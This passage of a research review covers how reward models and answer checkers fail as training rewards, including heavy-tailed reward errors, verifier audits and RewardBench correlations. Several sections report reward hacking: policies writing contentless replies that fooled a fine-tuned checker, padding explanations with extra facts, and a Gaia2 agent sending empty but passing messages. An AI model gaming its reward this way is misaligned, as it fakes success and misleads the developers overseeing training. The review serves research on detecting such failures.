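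KL divergence measures only how much a policy changes, so harmlessly rephrasing many answers can produce a larger divergence than adding a few very bad ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a few such bad answers can make a KL penalty fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

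The proof uses a policy that behaves like the original except that it occasionally writes an answer with an enormous score. In the table below, each policy's rare answers contribute at least 10 points to its average score. The original policy's chance of exceeding a score $t$ is assumed to be $1/t^2$ in the heavy-tailed column and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed column.

| Score of the rare answers | How often the policy writes them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
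|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| At least 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| At least 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points for almost no KL divergence by making its high-scoring answers rarer and their scores more extreme. In the bottom row, 99.99% of its answers are unchanged, so its true reward is about what it was before training. The theorem shows that the average score can even be made arbitrarily high while the KL divergence approaches zero. With the light tail, the KL divergence needed for the 10-point gain stays near 10.

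The result assumes that the original policy's scores have a heavy upper tail and a finite average, that the true reward is light-tailed, and that the score depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require errors to be independent of quality. A model with a limited answer length can't have strictly heavy-tailed scores, because it has only finitely many possible answers, but its score distribution can be close enough to heavy-tailed for the argument to matter.

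The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. They also tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for token sequences that one of the models overrates, but found none extreme enough to exploit in this way. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. For current reward models, the theorem mainly shows that this failure isn't ruled out, rather than that it is happening.

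A bounded reward would rule out the scenario, since no answer could have an enormous score, but it wouldn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. Overoptimization can also occur with light-tailed errors if the errors are larger for bad answers, as in best-of-n. The team proved that with light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit, but the proof requires errors to be independent of quality, which they probably aren't in practice.

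### Critics updated alongside the policy

Recent systems update the critic as part of training. *CineEvolve* (2026), a system for generating multi-shot videos, uses one model both to write storyboards and to criticize them. After each round of training as a writer, the model produces new storyboards, and a separate teacher model labels their defects. The labeled storyboards refresh a fixed-size pool of examples used to train the model as a critic. The stated reason is that the model makes different mistakes as its writing improves, so old examples no longer represent its failures.

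*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic together with an agent. To test the critic, the researchers let the agent make a second attempt at each task with or without the critic's feedback. The agent improved more with feedback throughout training, and the relative advantage of feedback grew in the late phase. That fits with the critic having kept up with the agent, but the test didn't include a frozen critic, so it can't show how much worse one would have done. The critic may also have become better just because it was trained for longer.

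A frozen critic can work well if it was trained on answers like those it will later score. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a value function that predicted correctness during an ordinary reinforcement-learning run, freezes it at step 800 and uses it as the only reward for a policy. The frozen critic ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 94% of the time on answers from steps 100 to 200 of the original run, and 96% of the time on answers from steps 700 to 800. It had trained alongside the policy throughout the run, so its training covered answers from all these stages. However, that policy was trained on real correctness checks, and a policy trained on the critic's score might expose errors in the critic that the original policy never did.

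Short training also limits the damage because it leaves little time for drift or exploitation. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a frozen 35-billion-parameter critic judged whether proposed ideas would improve a machine-learning system. The policy received a reward of 1 if most of the critic's verdicts predicted an improvement and -1 otherwise, with no experiments to check them. This reward improved the policy on some tasks, but one set of runs lasted only 40 steps.

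A critic's own score is not enough to detect that the critic has become unreliable, whether or not it is updated. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking disagreement between critics and looking for answers that have unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. It also advises testing the finished policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

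## Answer checkers that pass fixed tests, used as a training reward

Many questions in mathematics and science have a known answer, so developers can train a policy on them without a model of human preferences. The policy writes several replies to each question, and an answer checker compares each reply's final answer with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker's task looks easier than most other critics' tasks, because the checker is given the correct answer and only has to detect whether the reply matches it.

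Developers usually test a checker on a fixed set of labeled replies, nearly all of them real attempts at the problem. During training, the policy can write anything, and wrong replies that the checker accepts become more common. A checker can therefore do well on the test and still fail as a reward. This failure is sometimes much more abrupt than the one that occurs when a policy gradually drifts from a reward model's training data.

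### Accuracy on fixed replies

A rule-based checker is a program that compares an answer with the reference answer, either as text or as mathematical expressions. It often rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. A model-based checker is a language model that decides whether the two answers are equivalent. It recognizes more equivalent forms but can also accept wrong answers.

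In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 replies from several models, and had GPT-4o label each reply as right or wrong. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

On replies from a strong reasoning model, three popular rule-based checkers had precision of at least 99% but recall of 78% to 95%, meaning they rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers. On a dataset that includes subjects such as physics and finance, recall was only 35% to 58%. Recall was also lower on replies from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complex answers. A rule-based checker may therefore miss more correct answers as the policy improves.

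To recover these answers, the team built hybrid checkers, in which a language model rechecks every reply that the rules reject. One version used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, without further training. Another used a fine-tuned version of the same model. To train it, the team collected a larger model's replies to 1,000 questions, had the small model judge them, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's verdicts.

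Fine-tuning made the small model better at judging the replies that the rules had rejected, but it barely changed the performance of the complete hybrid. On DeepScaleR, the dataset the team later used for training, fine-tuning changed the hybrid's precision from 98.6% to 98.3% and its recall from 96.8% to 97.3%.

### The same checkers as rewards

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, using GRPO without a KL penalty. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, had the current policy answer them, and compared the checker's average reward with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's verdicts didn't affect training, so a growing gap was a sign that the policy was exploiting the checker.

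The precision and recall below cover only replies that the rules rejected. The AIME 2024 column gives the score of each run's best checkpoint on a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model added to the rules | Precision | Recall | AIME 2024 | Reward compared with GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.3% | Stayed close |
| Original 1.5B model | 68% | 49% | 20.4% | Stayed close |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 73% | 62% | 17.8% | Diverged after about 450 iterations |
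| xVerify, 3B | 90% | 78% | 21.7% | Stayed within 0.004 |

With the fine-tuned model, the reward suddenly rose while GPT-4o's verdicts on the replies became much worse, and training collapsed. Most of the replies that caused the rise had no mathematical content. The score in the table comes from before the collapse, so it doesn't reflect how badly the run ended.

The fine-tuned checker also failed on two other datasets, so the failure is unlikely to be due to one unlucky run. On another mathematics dataset, the policy trained with it reached a best average of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On the dataset that includes physics and finance, the policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its 36.4% before training, while rules alone raised it to 41.4%. But these comparisons left out the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the evidence that the original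 is more stable comes from one run.

### Why fine-tuning may weaken a checker

The fine-tuning data came from a capable model's attempts to solve problems. Probably all or nearly all of these attempts included an answer, so training did little to teach the checker to reject replies without one. The team also fine-tuned the checker partly to make its reasoning more concise, and a checker that reasons less may be more likely to miss that a reply contains no answer.

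The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Huang and colleagues tested the checkers on 13 kinds of empty, meaningless or manipulative replies, and their main results cover six of these. Fine-tuning made the small model accept five of the six more often, in one case raising the rate from 21.7% to 35.0%. The model accepted the sixth kind half as often after fine-tuning, but that was one of the two kinds the policy later exploited.

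The original model was also vulnerable, accepting between 5% and 26% of each of the six kinds of reply. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit it, but this explanation seems incomplete because the same policy exploited the fine-tuned version. Chance may also affect whether a policy writes such a reply early enough for training to reinforce it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because only the fine-tuned checker saw the question in its prompt.

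Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. xVerify is also fine-tuned, but it accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six kinds of strange replies. It gives its verdict directly, while the other checkers write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think strange replies can steer that reasoning. An xVerify model with only half a billion parameters was just as robust, so size doesn't explain the difference, though xVerify's training data might.

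### Why the error rate is a poor guide

A fixed test may be too small to include the replies that matter. If a policy wrote a reply without content once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 8,000 replies would have a 92% chance of containing none. Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 replies per iteration, or about 3.7 million in 450 iterations. At one in 100,000, about 37 of those would have no content.

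A single wrongly accepted reply can have a large effect on training. If all eight of the policy's replies to a hard question are wrong and the checker accepts one, GRPO gives that reply an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were correct, and gives the others -0.38.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that their pattern matters more than their rate. Suppose a checker accepts a random share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a random share $\rho^-$ of correct ones. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds the average for a wrong one by

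$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, $J$ (the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones) is 0.7. Training still favors correct answers, but with a weaker signal. The policy can learn to cause errors that depend on what it writes, but not random errors.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an exact checker for arithmetic. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in a certain format. But when the checker accepted any reply containing a particular word, final accuracy fell from the exact checker's 85.6% to 64.3% for a word the policy could add to an otherwise correct solution. It fell to 0.6% for another word, which led the policy to adopt an unreliable way of working.

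A checker that makes fewer errors can be a worse training reward. When the checker accepted near misses both above and below the right answer, accuracy leveled off. Training could collapse when the checker accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer, although it made fewer errors that way.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) had the checker accept exactly one wrong answer to each of 64 questions. The policy exploited these errors more when more questions shared the same wrong answer, even though the error rate stayed constant. Giving each question its own copy of the model removed the effect, so the policy was carrying over what it learned from one question to others. This helps explain why replies without content are so dangerous, since a policy can use them for any question.

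Accuracy on a fixed test still has some value. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Training against deliberately degraded verifiers

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program, the exact verifier, can compute the true reward for every reply. An access-control system allows or blocks an action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, explains which facts determined the decision. The exact verifier finds every minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. It then rewards explanations for citing relevant facts and penalizes them for citing others.

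The team degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained the policy on each version for 150 steps. The exact verifier scored every reply during training, but its scores did not affect the training. Before training, the team audited the degraded verifiers on prepared explanations, some accurate and others incomplete, padded or wrong. The audit measured selection error, the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. It also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average.

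The policy's true score was 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 | Policy improved |
| Checks whether the cited facts guarantee the decision | 20.8% | 0.67, 0.64 | Policy cited extra facts |
| Checks for relevant facts but ignores extra ones | 13.2% | 0.69 | Policy cited extra facts |
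| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.71 | Nearly all replies got full reward |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.68, 0.65 | Noise weakened learning |
| Treats similar facts as the same | 3.0% | 0.84, 0.81 | Little or no harm |
| Lacks one access rule | 2–4% | 0.88, 0.84 | No clear harm |
| Language-model judge | 9.0% | 0.87 | No clear harm |

The policy exploited the two verifiers that overlooked unnecessary facts. In one example from late in training, it cited eight facts when only three determined the decision. On held-out cases, the verifier that checked whether the facts were sufficient gave the policy a score of 0.94, but the policy's true score was 0.67.

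The policy stopped learning almost immediately under the verifier that checked only the decision. Every reply in a group usually earned the same reward, so 137 of 150 steps produced no update. The verifier that misread facts at random led to true scores about as low as those under the exploited verifiers. Its error rate was 15% per fact, so it misread at least one of the ten facts in 80% of replies. Unlike the rewards from the exploited verifiers, however, its rewards fell, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong.

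The audit predicted the type of outcome well when the team combined it with a short pilot run to measure how often all replies received the same reward. The team had guessed that the policy would exploit the language-model judge, because the judge's initial scores were too high. But in the audit the judge usually ranked explanations correctly, and it did no measurable harm.

The audit didn't reliably predict how much damage a verifier would do. A formula based on selection error and the share of steps that produced an update closely matched the damage in the original experiments, but the team fitted it after those runs. When they repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, the verifier that checked for sufficient facts lowered the true score in all ten new runs, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters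 and the amount of training didn't explain the difference.

The audit probably succeeded partly because it included padded explanations, which the policy learned to write. The ordinary test of mathematics checkers contained only attempted solutions. An audit could still miss a kind of reply that nobody thought to include.

### The Gaia2 verifier

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example, a benchmark in which agents use simulated smartphone apps. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference list of actions. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's ID and uses a language model to judge free text.

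When the team used an early version of the checker as a training reward, the agent exploited it on search tasks. These tasks require only one such action, a final message to the user, so the reward depended almost entirely on the language model's judgment. The agent learned to send increasingly complex messages that contained no useful information but passed the check. Adding a general check of the message's style stopped the exploitation in later experiments.

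On 450 hand-labeled attempts, the Gaia2 verifier matched the labels 98% of the time and had 99% precision. A language model that judged everything at once matched them 72% of the time and had 53% precision. Froger and colleagues don't give scores for the early version of the verifier, so it is unclear whether this test would have revealed its weakness.

### Comparing the remedies

The closest thing to a matched critic is a checker trained on the degenerate replies it may encounter. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut model outputs short and added them to a checker's training data as wrong answers. A truncated output can look like the beginning of a solution without containing an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that this reduced the acceptance rate for known contentless replies to 0.1%, but only in tests outside reinforcement learning.

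In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a judge on replies that had fooled it, then used it as a reward. The average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the new judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original. This is strong evidence that the original judge's lack of such examples was part of the problem. But a new search still found replies that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so a developer would probably need to repeat the process.

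Combining rules with a model mainly helps with correct answers in unusual forms, which rules alone can reject. Huang and colleagues' hybrid accepts an answer if either part accepts it, so a reply without content fails the rules, goes to the model, and is accepted if it fools the model. With the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, the hybrid improved average accuracy by 2.3 points over rules alone and took 25.7% more training time. Requiring both parts to accept would block most replies that fool the model, but it would again reject correct answers in unusual forms.

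Comparing strict and permissive checkers can still be useful before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends running both on many generated test cases and inspecting the cases where the two disagree.

A second check during training can catch errors that nobody anticipated. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer can't tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong. If the checker accepts two answers, its rewards are the same whether both are correct or only one is. More data from the same checker doesn't help, so the developer needs another source of information about correctness.

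Moya and colleagues tested audits as that source. Their policy had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer with the correct last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The team then audited accepted answers, labelling each as right or wrong, and used the labels to make the wrong ones less likely while trying not to slow the rise in the checker's reward. This raised accuracy to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. These audits were always right, but audits by people or stronger models wouldn't be on harder tasks.

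Occasional use of an exact checker helped less in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, using it every tenth step was enough to make a plateau temporary, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept writing the word that triggered the error. Targeting known errors may therefore need fewer labels than replacing the reward on some steps, though differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

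## Reward models chosen by their accuracy on pairs

Fixed tests also guide the earlier choice of reward model. Training a policy with every candidate would show which one works best, but each run is expensive. Developers therefore mostly compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) noted that it was still unclear whether this accuracy predicts how well the trained policy will perform.

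The benchmark can differ from policy training in the same ways that the reward model's own training does. Its pairs mostly come from models other than the policy, and it checks only which of two answers scores higher. Policy training uses the reward model to score the policy's own answers, and the size of the differences between those scores also matters.

### Equal accuracy, unequal training signals

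Suppose a policy writes four kinds of answers to a prompt equally often and almost never writes nonsense. Two critics score all five.

| Answer | True quality | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Good | 3 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Fair | 2 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Poor | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both critics have a pairwise accuracy of 90%, because each misorders only the good and fair answers. Their scores also cover the same range, and they would pick the same answer every time in best-of-n. But nearly all of critic B's range is the gap between nonsense and everything else. With the usual KL penalty at a strength of 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of an excellent answer over a poor one by 20 under critic A, but by only 1.35 under critic B.

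GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. This would hide the difference as long as the group contained no nonsense, but it would also enlarge any random error in critic B's small gaps.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this property as reward variance, the variance of a critic's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two randomly sampled answers:

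$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

In the example, the variance is 1.25 for critic A and 0.0125 for critic B. Policy-gradient training makes an answer more or less likely according to how far its score is from the average. If all the likely answers score close to the average, the policy barely changes.

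Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a variance 100 times lower makes this bound 4.6 times higher. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate critic can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast, and that which of two critics is better can depend on the starting policy. These last two results use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer.

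The team then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the true reward. Five of the six learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The team made the sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

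| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and -0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

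Those correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one accounts for much of the negative result for accuracy. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that a benchmark can be misleading, because the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback pairs and the least accurate on the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

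### RewardBench 2 and the choice of base model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder and compared its results with actual use. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the six categories, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. A critic that orders 90% of pairs correctly would pass 73% of these items if its errors were independent. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

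The sixth category, Ties, tests the gaps between scores. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow and has seven correct answers. The critic should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the margin between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scores 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1, the order is right, but a policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer red to green more strongly than green to brown.

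Scores on the benchmark predicted average best-of-n results well, with a correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven sets of tasks. All the answers came from this one policy, which the team chose partly because stronger policies left too little difference between good and bad selections.

The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The team trained the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 before training. The best-of-16 and training columns use different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared.

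| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu models, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu models, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

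In the top row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points but the trained policies differ by only 1.2. The reward models built from Llama scored highest on the benchmark and made the best selections, but hardly improved the policy. Training data doesn't explain this. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, a reward model built from Tulu scored 67.9 on the benchmark and raised the policy to 60.4, while two built from Llama scored 71.9 and 72.9 and raised it to 55.8 and 54.5.

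Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training alone can matter. The cause is less clear. It is unlikely that the Llama-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers poorly, because they selected well among answers from that policy before training. They may have given those answers scores that were too close together, or become less reliable as the policy changed. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from the model they were built from.

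The experiment used one starting policy and only three reward models built from Llama. Training a Llama policy with the same reward models would show whether sharing a base model matters or whether these reward models are poor training rewards. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model.

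### When accuracy does predict the result

An earlier experiment was more favorable to pairwise accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with 16,038 human preferences and 2,555 prompts that each have 32 answers checked for correctness. The study described earlier, of 65 pairings of reward models and tasks, used those checked answers. To see which measures predicted training results, the team had nine reward models choose preferred and rejected answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained a copy of that model on each set of choices with direct preference optimization, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

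Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the results. The correlation reached 0.80 when each reward model was judged mainly by its weakest categories of prompts, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one of them. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall barely correlated with the results. A critic can rank models correctly on average over many answers and still misjudge individual answers. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

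PPE doesn't test the effect of reward variance, because the reward models only chose the answers for each pair and the policy never received their scores. This may be one reason accuracy predicted so well. The sample also included only nine reward models, all popular and high-scoring, and one base model. In the final ratings, four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the base model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

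Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad critics. Malik and colleagues deliberately made three poor reward models by training them on reversed preferences, and the worst lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several policies. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but those gains didn't carry over to the true reward. High variance therefore speeds up training toward whatever the critic scores highly, even when the critic is wrong. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

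Malik and colleagues therefore call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training. Differences between high scores seem to matter least. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on training a family of reasoning models, found that higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better policies and suggests that the benchmark is nearly saturated above 90. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

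### Tests that include the policy

More recently, researchers have tried to measure which errors matter for a particular policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some ranking errors do little harm. Suppose a policy's answers score 1 on average, and the critic gives a preferred answer -2 and a rejected one -1. This counts as an error in pairwise accuracy, but training would discourage both answers. If the critic instead gave the rejected answer 3, training would reinforce it.

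Some reward errors even help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others -1, and the policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one. With accurate rewards, it settled on the mediocre answer and then improved very slowly. When the mediocre answer was wrongly given -1, the policy moved directly to the best one. A less accurate critic can therefore train a policy faster, and not only because of reward variance.

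Shang and colleagues therefore changed pairwise accuracy so that it ignores an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They tested the new measure by training each of four policies three times with each of 13 reward models. The measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor than accuracy on the prompts used for policy training. The main tests used another reward model's scores as the true reward, and judgments by a GPT model gave similar results.

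For judges that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) also checks whether a correct verdict has a sound rationale. On one benchmark, this stricter score correlated at 0.95 with the performance of the trained policies, while verdict accuracy alone was a weak predictor.

A more direct test samples the policy's answers and calculates what a reward model would encourage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use the fact that early training changes the average of any feature $f$ roughly in proportion to its covariance with the reward:

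$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\approx\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}(f,r)\big]$$

Here $\kappa$ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. If $f$ is the true reward, the covariance is high only when a critic's scores both track quality and differ substantially across the policy's answers. In the earlier example, the covariance is 1.0 for critic A and 0.1 for critic B, so training on critic A's scores should initially raise true quality ten times as fast.

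Wang and colleagues used this formula to predict the effects of editing a reward model, replacing $r$ with the change in score. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from the current policy and scored them with the old and new reward models. They then did 54 training runs, starting from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Under a rule set in advance, they excluded two of the eight edits because these made answers grow uncontrollably long. For the other six, the method predicted 20 changes, such as more headings or fewer list markers, whose direction was the same in every version of the policy, and it got all 20 directions right. For three real upgrades to the reward model, it explained 66% of the change in the measured features.

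Forecasts of quality held for fewer steps. The covariance ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between the reward model's score and stronger judges' scores, but only over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking had reversed for the artificial edits but not for the real upgrades. When the team repeated the calculation on answers from a later checkpoint, some incentives had grown and others had changed sign.
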